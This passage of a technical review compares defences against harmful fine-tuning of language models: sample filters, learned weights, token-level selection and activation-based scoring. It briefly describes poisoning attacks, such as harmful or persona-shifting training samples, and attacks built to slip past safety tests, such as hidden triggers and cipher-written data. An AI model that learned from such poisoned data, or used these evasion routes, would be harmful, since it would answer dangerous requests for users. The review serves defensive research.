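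|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| GradShield, one search | 1 | 2 | 26 | 45 | 95 |
| GradShield, two searches | – | – | 1 | 0 | 25 |

When up to 30% of the data was harmful, the first cut was enough. At 50% and 70%, the model was safe only after a second search. At 90%, the first cut achieved almost nothing, and a quarter of the answers still contained no refusal after the second search. This may be because, with so few benign samples, the two curves partly divided the harmful group instead of separating it from the benign one.

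The figure of less than 6% given earlier is from the paper's abstract and does not hold for every experiment. It fits most of the tests with 100 harmful samples among 1,100. In four of these tests, which covered news sorting, school mathematics and two sets of science questions, the rate was between 0% and 5%, compared with at least 96% without a defence. Task accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. GradShield worked about as well on three other models, including Llama 2 7B.

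GradShield also handled samples that do not look harmful. These "identity-shifting" samples contain no dangerous answers, but they teach the model to take on a persona that always obeys. A hundred of them raised the compliance rate to 75% without a defence, and GradShield lowered it to 1%.

The search takes more compute than the researchers estimate. They put the overhead at 25% for a typical job of four passes, because scoring takes about as long as one pass. But a job that needs filtering has already gone through one full training run, and each search adds another, so a job with one search takes almost nine passes instead of four. Files that pass the first test need no extra training, so the extra compute mainly affects customers with harmful data.

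### What GradShield needs instead of the harmful share

GradShield relies on a safety test instead of knowing what share of the data is harmful. The Berkeley researchers assume this test is a "gold standard". They exclude attacks designed to get past it, such as a hidden trigger that makes an apparently safe model misbehave, or harmful conversations written in a cipher. In those cases, the first model would pass the test, so the filter would never run.

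The provider still has to set pass marks for safety and for the customer's task, but these are easier to choose than τ. Unlike a limit on squared distances between embeddings, a limit on the percentage of unsafe answers means the same thing for every customer. OpenAI and Microsoft already test fine-tuned models against fixed limits, so they would not need to develop this part.

The search does not depend on GradShield's score, so a provider could also use it with SAFT or SEAL, training on a shorter or longer part of the ranking until the model passed a safety test. For a file of 1,000 samples, a binary search over the ranks would need at most about ten training runs, and a good first guess reduces that to one or two. If the ranking is poor, the only safe cut might remove too much of the benign data. But a filter can still work when the harmful share is unknown, if the provider can test and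 retrain the model.

The filter also needs a well-aligned model to compute the scores. When the researchers used versions of the model already trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful samples from the rest, and the models trained on the filtered data were highly harmful.

### Why learned weights do not need the harmful share

The scheduler's harmful score hardly changed between harmful shares of 0% and 90%, even though the scheduler had no information about the share. This is stronger evidence than the published sweeps for SAFT or SEAL provide. The scheduler compares each sample's loss with the file's mean loss, which helps to explain the result. Suppose every benign sample has a loss of 0.6 and every harmful one a loss of 2.2. With equal weights, the mean is 0.76 if 10% of the samples are harmful, 1.4 if half are, and 2.04 if 90% are. In each case, the harmful samples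 are above the mean and lose weight, while the benign ones are below it and gain weight.

The softmax makes this comparison possible. Hu and colleagues also considered a sigmoid, which turns each $\omega_i$ into a separate weight between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{\sigma}(\omega_i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\omega_i)}, \qquad \Delta \omega_i = -\bar{\sigma}(\omega_i)\big(1 - \bar{\sigma}(\omega_i)\big)\,\ell(\theta; z_i).$$

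Since the loss is positive, this change is always negative, so every weight falls and the loss affects only how fast. In the standard test on film reviews, the sigmoid cut the harmful score by only about half, from 33.7 without a defence to 16.7, while the softmax cut it to 1.2.

With the softmax, all the weights cannot fall together. Adding up the changes from the update rule described earlier gives

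$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta \omega_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) + \bar{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega) = -\bar{\ell} + \bar{\ell} = 0,$$

because the weights add up to one. Whenever one $\omega_i$ falls, at least one other has to rise. In a file with 900 harmful samples and 100 film reviews, the weight that the harmful samples lose goes to the reviews, each of which can end up with as much as ten times its original weight.

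### The settings that remain

A provider using the scheduler still has to make choices, and at least the choice of prior matters a great deal. The default prior makes no assumption about the weights. When Hu and colleagues instead used Gaussian priors, which treat values near a chosen centre as more likely, the harmful score rose to between about 20 and 22.

The update rule suggests why. A Gaussian prior pulls each $\omega_i$ back towards the centre more strongly the further it moves, while the push from the loss shrinks in proportion to the sample's weight. Suppose the weights average one, a harmful sample has a loss 1.2 above the mean, and the prior has a variance of 1. If $\omega_i$ has fallen by *d*, the push is 1.2 × exp(−*d*) and the pull is *d*. These balance when *d* is about 0.64, which leaves the sample with 53% of its original weight. Without the prior, the weight could keep falling.

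So the good results depend on using a flat prior. This is easier than choosing τ, because the same flat prior worked at every share of harmful data. But Bayesian methods routinely use Gaussian priors, and a provider that used one here would lose most of the protection.

The initial values, by contrast, hardly affected the results. If every sample starts at the same value, this follows directly from the softmax. Adding a constant *c* to every $\omega_i$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*c*), which cancels out:

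$$\frac{\exp(\omega_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(\omega_j + c)} = \frac{\exp(\omega_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\omega_j)}.$$

The samples have equal weights whether they all start at 0.1 or at 5. The results are therefore stable across these starting values, but this doesn't show how well the method works with other settings, such as how fast the weights change. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for the weights and 0.00001 for the model. If the weights changed much more slowly, the model might learn the harmful samples before they lost their influence.

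When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the size of the alignment dataset made little difference to the scheduler. Its harmful score stayed between 1.2 and 1.7 with between 100 and 1,500 alignment samples. The score for Booster, the preparation method described earlier, fell from 62.2 with the smallest dataset to 8.1 with the largest.

### When every sample is harmful

A relative rule has no benign samples to favor if the whole file is harmful. It still gives more weight to samples with below-average losses, even though they are as harmful as the rest. The softmax keeps the total weight the same, so the file as a whole has as much influence as before.

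Antibody has the same problem with any batch that contains only harmful samples, which can also happen at lower harmful shares. If 90% of a file is harmful, between 18% and 19% of batches of 16 would contain no benign samples. The Monash researchers tested harmful shares of up to 25%, where such batches almost never occur.

The model trained with the scheduler still had a low harmful score when the fine-tuning file was entirely harmful, but that run used five times the usual amount of alignment data. Since the weights could only shift influence from one harmful sample to another, most of the protection must have come from training on the safe answers at the same time. To measure what the weights added, one would have to compare the result with ordinary training on the same mixture.

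Such a file also contains no task to learn, so the scheduler produces a safe model without the customisation the customer paid for. GradShield would more likely reject the job, because any cut strict enough for the model to pass the safety test would leave almost no data, and that model would probably fail the test of the customer's task.

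## What misclassified samples cost, and whether weights reduce the cost

A filter with a well-placed threshold still makes mistakes, because some benign samples score higher than some harmful ones. A false positive removes a useful sample from the customer's data, which can lower task accuracy, and a false negative leaves a harmful sample in, which can make the model less safe.

In published tests, false negatives have done much more harm than false positives. In the film-review experiment described earlier, the first 50 harmful samples in a file of 1,000 raised the harmful score by about 21 points. Losing benign samples usually made little difference. When Choi and colleagues removed about a third of the BeaverTails mixture at random, the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers even rose slightly, from 0.504 to 0.526, though that model could already answer such questions.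 False positives also tend to cluster. A filter for violent text would remove exactly the samples that Ayala's classifier needed, and a small number of such errors could ruin its performance on the task.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) measures the harm from false negatives more directly. The researchers filtered training data with two moderation models and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on the rest. On PureBad, which contains only harmful samples, Granite Guardian missed 3% and Llama Guard 3 missed 18%. The fine-tuned model's safety score on the harmful requests in AdvBench, where higher is better, was 79.2% with Granite Guardian as the filter and 56.4% with Llama Guard 3. The two filters may also have missed different kinds of samples, so the number of misses might not explain the whole gap.

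Huang and colleagues report that the moderation model released with BeaverTails missed 7.71% of harmful samples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. They conclude that simple detection is not sufficient. How much these errors matter depends on the share of harmful samples. If 100 of 1,000 samples were harmful, filtering with this model would leave in about 8 of them, less than 1% of the remaining data. If 900 were harmful, it would leave in about 69, or 42% of the remaining data.

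The survey presents SAFT, SEAL and the Bayesian Data Scheduler as successive improvements on this kind of filter, but its table of error rates covers only the moderation model. It also does not identify which defences work best against which attacks, because the papers test different attacks on different datasets.

### SAFT's errors in detail

As estimated earlier, SAFT removed about 980 samples from the BeaverTails mixture with 30% harmful data. The figures used for that estimate also show how SAFT's errors break down.

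| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 530 | 370 | 900 |
| Benign | 452 | 1,648 | 2,100 |
| Total | 982 | 2,018 | 3,000 |

*Precision* is the fraction of removed samples that are harmful, and *recall* is the fraction of harmful samples that the filter removes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{530}{982} = 53.97\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{530}{900} = 58.89\%.$$

Almost half of the removed samples were therefore benign, and the customer lost more than a fifth of the benign data. Filtering reduced the harmful share of the file from 30% to 18%, leaving 370 harmful samples.

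Precision and recall describe a single cut, while AUROC should describe the whole ranking. But SAFT's AUROC of 0.687 equals the average of its recall (58.89%) and the fraction of benign samples it keeps (78.48%), which is how AUROC works out when a judge gives only yes-or-no answers. The same holds for all six versions of SAFT that Choi and colleagues compare, so they seem to have computed AUROC from the yes-or-no verdicts after the cut. The AUROC of the full ranking is probably somewhat higher, and a benign sample may outscore a harmful one less often than the earlier estimate of almost a third of the time.

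If the moderation model's error rates carried over to this mixture, it would miss about 69 harmful samples and remove 76 benign ones, leaving a harmful share of 3%. This would be far better than SAFT's result, although the survey describes SAFT as the more effective detector. The comparison favours the moderation model because it was trained on labelled examples, probably similar to these, while SAFT uses labels only to choose its settings.

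These counts also depend on the labels being correct. Choi and colleagues suggest that some of the samples labelled benign were weakening safety too. If so, removing them was not really an error, which could explain why SAFT did slightly better than a filter that followed the labels exactly.

### Do soft weights make errors cheaper?

The Bayesian Data Scheduler paper argues that continuous weights reduce the effect of both kinds of error. This is true of any one misclassified sample. But continuous weights also reduce the influence of benign samples that a hard cutoff would correctly keep, and give some influence back to harmful samples that it would correctly remove. Overall, weighting could do better or worse than a cutoff.

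The Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933, helps settle whether weights reduce the harm from misclassified samples. It covers tests that decide between two hypotheses. Among tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that detects the most real cases ranks observations by how much more likely they are under one hypothesis than the other, then cuts at a fixed point. A test that decides partly at random can't do better. Applying the lemma to training data is an inference, not a finding of the papers on these defences, and it treats a weight of 0.3 as a 30% chance of keeping the sample.

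The argument assumes that the scores are fixed, that a higher score always means a higher likelihood of harm, and that a sample's influence on the model is proportional to its weight. Under these assumptions, if a soft rule and the best cut keep the same benign weight, the soft rule keeps at least as much harmful weight.

A hypothetical file contains 900 samples in three groups, each with a different score. A group's score is the true fraction of its samples that are harmful, and each sample's soft weight is one minus its score.

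| Score | Benign samples | Harmful samples | Soft weight | Benign weight kept | Harmful weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 540 | 60 | 0.9 | 486 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 660 | 240 | – | 540 | 120 |

A cut that keeps only the first group keeps the same benign weight as the soft rule, 540, but a harmful weight of 60 instead of 120. The soft rule lowers the total weight of the 60 harmful samples that the cut misses from 60 to 54, but it gives a total weight of 66 to the 180 harmful samples that the cut removes.

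The proof is short. Suppose group *g* has $b_g$ benign and $h_g$ harmful samples, and a soft rule gives it a weight $w_g$ between 0 and 1. The cut gives it a weight $c_g$, which is 1 if the ratio $h_g / b_g$ is below some limit *r* and 0 if it is above. (If the ratio is exactly *r*, the cut can keep part of the group to match the soft rule's benign weight.) Then, for every group,

$$(w_g - c_g)(h_g - r\,b_g) \ge 0.$$

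If the cut keeps a group, neither factor is positive. If it removes the group, neither factor is negative. At the limit itself, the second factor is zero. Write *B* for the total benign weight and *H* for the total harmful weight under each rule. Adding up all the groups gives

$$(H_{\text{soft}} - H_{\text{cut}}) - r\,(B_{\text{soft}} - B_{\text{cut}}) \ge 0.$$

When both rules keep the same benign weight, the second bracket is zero, so the soft rule keeps at least as much harmful weight as the cut.

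The scheduler can give a sample more than its original weight, but this does not give soft weighting an advantage over hard selection. If weights could go up to 10, the best rule would give every sample either 10 or 0. A provider could get much the same result by training for more passes on only the safest samples.

The five-sample example near the start also fits this argument. A cut at 0.6 would have kept all four units of the task and none of the harm, whereas soft weighting kept 3.2 units of the task and 0.1 of harm.

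### Where weights can still win

The lemma compares soft weights with the best cut, which a provider may not be able to find. In the 900-sample file, a slightly higher cut would also keep the middle group and leave a harmful weight of 160. A cut above 0.8 would remove nothing, leaving all 240 harmful samples in. The soft rule, at 120, is worse than the best cut but safer than either of these cuts, so it can be a sensible hedge for a provider that cannot tell where to cut.

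Adaptive weights also don't rely on fixed scores. *Antibody* found a much wider gap between harmful and benign samples after fine-tuning than before it, so a method that keeps updating its scores can correct early mistakes. This doesn't require soft weights, since a provider could also recompute the scores and make a new hard selection after every pass.

A sample's influence may not be proportional to its weight either. Experiments on weighted training suggest that samples with small weights can have more influence than those weights imply, which would favour removal. A soft rule would work better if the model still learned nearly everything it could from a benign sample at half its usual weight, but almost nothing from a harmful sample at a tenth. The model could then learn most of the task and very little of the harmful behaviour.

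Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it largely disappeared after many passes through the data. By then, networks trained with different class weights agreed on test photos about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (82% and 78%). The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

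A large network can fit every training example, so it learns a sample with a low weight more slowly but still learns it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and extend the explanation to weights that are learned along with the model. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise describes models trained with different sample weights as approaching similar solutions in the long run.

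Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. But a provider relying on it would have to choose the penalty's strength, which has no obvious connection to how harmful a sample is.

Experiments on harmful fine-tuning use far fewer passes than the 1,000 in the photo experiment, but they may still come close to this situation. Huang and colleagues train for 20 passes because the training loss is almost zero by then, which means the model has fitted nearly all the data. Under those conditions, a model might still learn a harmful sample with a fixed weight of 0.1, whereas a removed sample has no influence however long training lasts.

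This problem affects the scheduler less because a harmful sample's weight can keep falling, and the model trains on refusals at the same time. But a weight close to zero practically removes the sample, so some of the scheduler's success may come from weights that end up working almost like a filter.

### Filtering and weighting mislabelled data

Researchers have long faced a similar choice with noisy labels, which are wrong labels on training examples, such as "dog" on a photo of a cat. *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks* (2013) describes the trade-off: filtering has generally improved accuracy but can discard useful examples, while weighting keeps them all.

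*Becoming More Robust to Label Noise with Classifier Diversity* (2014) describes a filter and a weighting method that both use a group of learning algorithms to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. The filter removes an example if half of the algorithms misclassify it, a threshold the researchers found generally better than 70% or 90%. The weighting method scales each example's effect on training by the estimated probability. This is close to the case covered by the lemma, where a fixed score can serve as either a cut or a weight.

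Later work focuses more on improving the score. Many methods keep the examples with the lowest loss, since a high loss can indicate a wrong label. According to *Self-Filtering* (2022), this also discards correctly labelled examples near the boundary between two classes, which badly hurts accuracy on new data. The scheduler and SEAL's memory-saving version could also mistake difficult samples for bad ones. *Self-Filtering* is a hard selection method that instead scores each example by how much the model's predictions for it fluctuate. It updates its selection as training continues, so its scores can improve.

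*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) also finds that the choice of metric matters when a dataset contains both difficult and mislabelled examples. On two datasets with real labelling errors, models trained on the data its filter kept were clearly more accurate than those trained with other filters. A better metric would also help a soft rule, so these gains do not favour either hard selection or weighting.

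Learned weights usually need some trusted data. *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting* (2023) selects a few examples from the training set and asks human annotators for the correct labels, which then guide the weights. In harmful fine-tuning, the trusted data is the alignment dataset, which does not come from the customer's file. It can help identify samples that conflict with safety, but it contains no information about which difficult benign samples the task needs.

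Wrong labels often push the model in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out, while harmful samples all push it towards complying with harmful requests. A method that copes well with 5% wrong labels could therefore still fail with 5% harmful samples.

### Removing tokens instead of samples

A filter can also reduce the harm from its errors by removing less at a time. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) keeps the hard decision but applies it to individual tokens. Its method, TOSS, leaves the tokens it filters out of the loss, so the model still reads them as context but does not learn to produce them.

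Li and colleagues first examined where fine-tuning changes a model's answers. The largest shifts towards harmful behaviour came in the first few tokens, where a refusal would normally begin. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the loss made the model safer but worse at the customer's task. Some later tokens also shifted the model towards harmful behaviour, so excluding tokens by position alone was not enough.

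TOSS therefore trains two reference models, starting from the aligned model. One learns from harmful answers and has parameters $\theta_h$, and the other learns from good examples of the task and has parameters $\theta_u$. The score of token *j* in sample *i* is

$$S_{ij} = \log \frac{P(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}; \theta_h)}{P(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}; \theta_u)},$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt and $y_{i,<j}$ is the answer up to that point. If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the task model gives it 0.1, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the quantity on which the Neyman–Pearson lemma says to cut. The cut would be ideal only if the two models described harmful and benign text perfectly.

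TOSS ranks all the tokens in the file together and removes the top 10%. A variant that removed 10% of each answer was much less safe, because harmful answers contain more tokens that need removing. In many benign samples, TOSS removed almost nothing.

An extended version, TOSS-Pro, adds the samples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful reference data, retrains the harmful model and scores the file again. Li and colleagues tested both versions on the dataset from SEAL's main experiments. The table again gives win rates against a model trained on the whole file, this time judged by GPT-4o.

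| Method | Llama 3: HH | Llama 3: HEx-PHI | Llama 3: SlimOrca | Llama 2: HH | Llama 2: HEx-PHI | Llama 2: SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

TOSS also did well on school mathematics, where accuracy can be measured objectively. After training on a mixture of mathematical and harmful samples, Llama 3 solved 63.0% of the test problems with TOSS, 60.6% with SEAL and 58.6% with no defence. So even if TOSS removed some useful tokens, it did not lower accuracy overall.

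However, the comparison puts SEAL at a disadvantage. Every selection method removed 10%, which for SEAL meant 10% of the samples. Almost 20% of the samples were potentially harmful, so even a perfect ranking would have left about half of those in. SEAL's main results here therefore understate what it could do, although TOSS did better at every percentage that Li and colleagues tried.

The same problem may affect their most direct comparison of removing tokens with removing samples. They averaged the token scores in each sample and removed the samples with the highest averages, which was much less effective than removing tokens. If they also removed only 10% of the samples here, many harmful ones must have remained.

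TOSS depends heavily on its reference data. Llama 2's win rate on HEx-PHI was about 70 with 1,300 harmful samples for the reference model, but fell to 43.8 with 500, which is worse than no defence. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised the lower figure to 73.9. In the main experiments, the reference data also closely resembled the customer's data. The harmful examples came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and the useful ones came from OpenOrca, a collection related to SlimOrca. SEAL had a similar advantage in its tests, but only for the benign part of the file.

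A model can have a high win rate and still be unsafe. Li and colleagues made the test harder by leaving privacy violations out of the harmful reference data and adding them to the customer's file. TOSS still had a win rate of 90.8 on HEx-PHI, but the model complied with 53% of the harmful prompts, compared with 88% without a defence.

Star-DSS, the token-weighting method mentioned earlier, comes from *Shape it Up!* and is a soft counterpart to TOSS. A guardrail model reads the answer in chunks and estimates the probability *v* that the answer so far is safe. The loss for each token in the chunk is then

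$$v \, \ell_{\text{task}} + (1-v) \, \lambda_{\text{KL}} \, \ell_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term, $\ell_{\text{task}}$, is the ordinary training loss. The second, $\ell_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the aligned model, and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ sets how much this counts. When *v* is 0.9, the model mostly learns the customer's text, whereas at 0.1 the loss mostly pulls it back towards its original behaviour.

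Suspicious text therefore loses influence and also triggers a correction, which the lemma does not cover. But a hard rule could apply the same correction to every token it removes, so this advantage does not depend on soft weights. The guardrail's errors still matter. The researchers prove a limit on how harmful the fine-tuned model can become, and it depends partly on how often the guardrail is wrong.

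## Harmless-looking samples that weaken safety

Filters and learned weights work only if dangerous samples differ measurably from the rest of the training data in wording, internal representations or loss. Harm labels may miss some damaging samples. On the BeaverTails mixture with a 30% harmful share, SAFT reached a harmful score of 29.6, slightly better than the 32.0 from removing exactly the samples labelled harmful.

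The two training sets were almost the same size, with 2,100 and about 2,020 samples, so SAFT's advantage did not come from training on less data. This makes Choi and colleagues' explanation, that some samples labelled benign also weaken safety, more plausible. But the gap is only 2.4 points, and SAFT's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs. The comparison also omits the model's score before fine-tuning. Part of the 32.0 may predate fine-tuning or come from the moderation model's mistakes. Experiments on data with no harmful samples provide clearer evidence.

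### Benign data that resembles harmful data

Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets can weaken a model's safety. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) identified subsets of benign data that weaken safety more than the rest. They found that these samples lie close to harmful examples and far from safe ones, both in the model's representations and in the gradients they produce.

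Their gradient method needs a set of harmful examples and a set of safe ones. Write $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the average gradients on the two sets. The score of a sample is then

$$s_i = \nabla \ell(\theta; z_i) \cdot \big( g_{\text{harm}} - g_{\text{safe}} \big),$$

with the gradients computed on only the first ten tokens of each answer. A high score means that training on the sample changes the model in much the same way as training on harmful answers would, whatever the sample is about. (GradShield's score also estimates what a sample does to the model, rather than judging its text.)

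In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated this method on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They ranked the samples, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on either the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked, and tested it on the direct harmful requests in DirectHarm4. Before fine-tuning, the model's harmful score was 12.75. The highest-ranked Dolly samples raised it to 79.25, although nobody had added harmful data. The lowest-ranked Dolly samples raised it to 55.5, so a low rank did not guarantee that a sample was safe.

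### Measuring compliance inside the model

Two newer methods score samples using the model's internal representations, which takes much less computation than using gradients. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (EMNLP 2025) introduced the first, LARF. It finds the layers that matter most for safety by scaling each layer's activations up or down and checking how the model's answers change on prompts it tends to refuse unnecessarily. It then compares each sample's representation at those layers with those of safe and unsafe reference examples. A sample counts as risky if it is close to the unsafe examples and far from the safe ones.

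The second method, DataShield, is based on an explanation of why benign data weakens safety. Zhang and colleagues measured two directions in the model's activations, one separating harmful prompts from harmless ones and the other separating answers that comply from answers that refuse. In the middle layers these directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the model handles the two distinctions separately. After benign fine-tuning, the activations for harmful prompts still formed a distinct group but had moved a long way towards compliance. On this account, the model can still detect a harmful request but is more likely to answer it. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not test whether undoing the shift would restore refusals.

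To find the compliance direction, DataShield uses 100 dangerous prompts, each with one compliant answer and one refusal. Let $h_l(x, y)$ be the average activation at layer *l* over the tokens of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_l\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{comply}}\big) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_l\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}}\big).$$

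The method then picks the layer where this direction separates the two kinds of answer most cleanly, according to the ratio

$$\frac{v_l^{\top} S_{\text{between}} \, v_l}{v_l^{\top} \big( S_{\text{between}} + S_{\text{within}} \big) v_l}.$$

Here $S_{\text{between}}$ measures the spread between the two groups and $S_{\text{within}}$ measures the spread within each group. If compliant answers average 3 along the direction and refusals average −3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. With a standard deviation of 3, the ratio falls to 0.5.

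At the chosen layer, the score of a customer's sample is how much further its answer lies towards compliance than the answer $\hat{y}_i$ that the original model would have given:

$$s_i = \big( h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i) \big) \cdot v.$$

One high-ranked Dolly sample asks how to fake an illness to skip school, and the answer explains how to warm a thermometer on a lightbulb. If the model's own, more cautious answer lay at −1 and the training answer at 2, the score would be 3. A low-ranked sample asks whether cats have wings. The model would have given nearly the same answer anyway, so the score would be close to zero. (The positions are invented, but the samples are real.)

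Unlike SAFT, DataShield fixes its direction in advance, so the score does not depend on how much of the file is harmful.

Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield replaces $h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)$ with the activation at the last token of the prompt. To justify this, Zhang and colleagues compared average scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance across seven datasets and found correlations above 0.9. But the datasets included both compliant answers and refusals, and a score that only separated the two would correlate strongly. In a benign file nearly every answer complies, so the filter has to rank compliant answers against one another.

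The fine-tuning results are better evidence that it can. The table shows Llama 3's harmful scores on DirectHarm4 after training on 1,000 samples from either end of each ranking. Llama Guard 3 ranked the samples by their estimated probability of being unsafe.

| Ranking method | Alpaca, highest-ranked | Alpaca, lowest-ranked | Dolly, highest-ranked | Dolly, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 43.75 | 18.75 | 82.5 | 66.75 |
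| Gradients (He, Xia and Henderson) | 51.25 | 30.0 | 79.25 | 55.5 |
| LARF | 50.5 | 1.25 | 81.5 | 9.5 |
| DataShield | 63.75 | 1.5 | 91.0 | 2.0 |

All four methods could find damaging samples in Dolly, but only LARF and DataShield could also find samples that were safe to train on. Fine-tuning on the samples these two methods ranked lowest made the model safer than it had been before. Harmless-looking samples therefore differ measurably in their effect on safety, at least at the extremes.

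Training on 1,000 random samples raised the harmful score to about 37 for both Alpaca and Dolly. This baseline may be unreliable, because on another test set the two datasets' random results are identical to two decimal places for all three models. The large gap between the two ends of DataShield's ranking does not depend on this baseline.

### What a 20% cut leaves behind

A provider would want to keep most of the file rather than only its safest 1,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 samples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned on the rest. They did the same with LARF and SEAL. The table again gives harmful scores on DirectHarm4.

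| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All data | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 16.25 | 15.0 | 14.25 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.0 | 66.75 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.75 | 42.5 | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 53.75 | 50.25 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.75 | 43.75 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5 | 78.5 | 55.25 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

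DataShield did best in every row, but only Llama 3 on Alpaca came close to its original safety, and fine-tuning had done little damage there. On Dolly, DataShield reversed between 29% and 48% of the increase in harmful score. Llama 3 did worst, still giving harmful answers to 60% of the requests. Its scores were also high on two other test sets, at 56.5 on HarmBench (3.5 before fine-tuning) and 40.7 on HEx-PHI (5.9 before).

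The experiment has no baseline that removes 20% of the data at random. GradSafe, another filter in the comparison, is a rough substitute. It removed the same number of samples from Llama 3.1's data and lowered the score by less than four points, so most of the improvement with LARF and DataShield probably came from which samples they removed.

It is harder to explain why so much damage remains. Zhang and colleagues, like Choi and colleagues, describe a benign file as a mixture of harmful and harmless samples. But they also give a different account, in which the shift towards compliance is the cumulative effect of all the training samples. Suppose the samples' contributions to the shift decline linearly from the top of the ranking to zero at the bottom. The top fifth then accounts for 36% of the total, so removing it would leave 64% in place even if the ranking were perfect. If this is roughly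 right, there is no separate group of dangerous samples to remove, and a provider can only increase safety by giving up data.

A stricter cut might well have helped, since the 1,000 safest Dolly samples did no damage. Zhang and colleagues took the 20% figure from earlier work and used it for every dataset. If a file has no labelled harmful samples, its harmful share is zero, so knowing that share would not help a provider choose the percentage.

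Stricter filtering would also remove mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions, which made up most of the high-risk Dolly samples. These samples had longer answers than the low-risk ones, which were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage. One of the top-ranked samples is a parent's reflection on the joys and frustrations of raising children. A customer who wants a brainstorming assistant would lose the most relevant part of their data. The filtering experiment measured only safety, so it doesn't show how much worse that customer's model would become.

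The risk also depends on the model. The same kind of Alpaca data raised the harmful score by 11 points for Llama 3 and by about 51 for Llama 3.1. A provider that scores a file with one model and fine-tunes a different model on it, as SEAL's lower-compute version does, could therefore misjudge the risk.

### Do loss-based weights do better?

SEAL is a direct test of a loss-based ranking on benign data. It reduced the damage in every row of the table, but less than LARF and DataShield did, and the order was the same on the other two test sets. SEAL also took 40 hours on two GPUs to rank 10,000 Alpaca samples, compared with half an hour on one GPU for DataShield and about ten minutes for LARF.

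These results for SEAL come from a competitor, and some of them are doubtful. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the samples that SEAL ranked highest and lowest, 16 of the 18 harmful scores were identical for the two ends of the ranking. Different training sets are unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied one set of results into the wrong place. The results for the 20% cut don't have this problem. But SEAL uses its weights only to make a hard cut, so even these results are weak evidence about continuous weights that change during training.

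The Bayesian Data Scheduler does use such weights, but its only test without harmful data is too easy. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews alone, and the harmful score was 1.3 with no defence and 1.1 with the scheduler, so there was almost no damage to prevent. The task was also to classify the reviews, and DataShield ranks classification data among the least risky kinds.

Their AlpacaEval experiment is more informative because its ordinary instructions are much closer to Dolly's open-ended questions. The file consisted of 70 harmful samples and 630 ordinary instructions with answers by GPT-4. After 100 passes through this file, the harmful score was 40.7 with no defence and 2.3 with the scheduler. If the ordinary instructions did any damage, the scheduler evidently kept it small. But the file was less than a tenth the size of those in the DataShield experiment. The refusals in the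 alignment dataset also came from the same collection as the test prompts, so a model could do well on this test and still comply with other dangerous requests.

It is also unclear whether any gain in safety would come from the weights. Unlike a harmful sample, a parent's reflections on raising children do not contradict the refusals in the alignment dataset. Long, free-form answers may have a higher loss than one-word labels because they are harder to predict, so the scheduler might reduce the weight of risky samples for a reason unrelated to safety. That difference in loss would largely disappear in a file of only open-ended answers.

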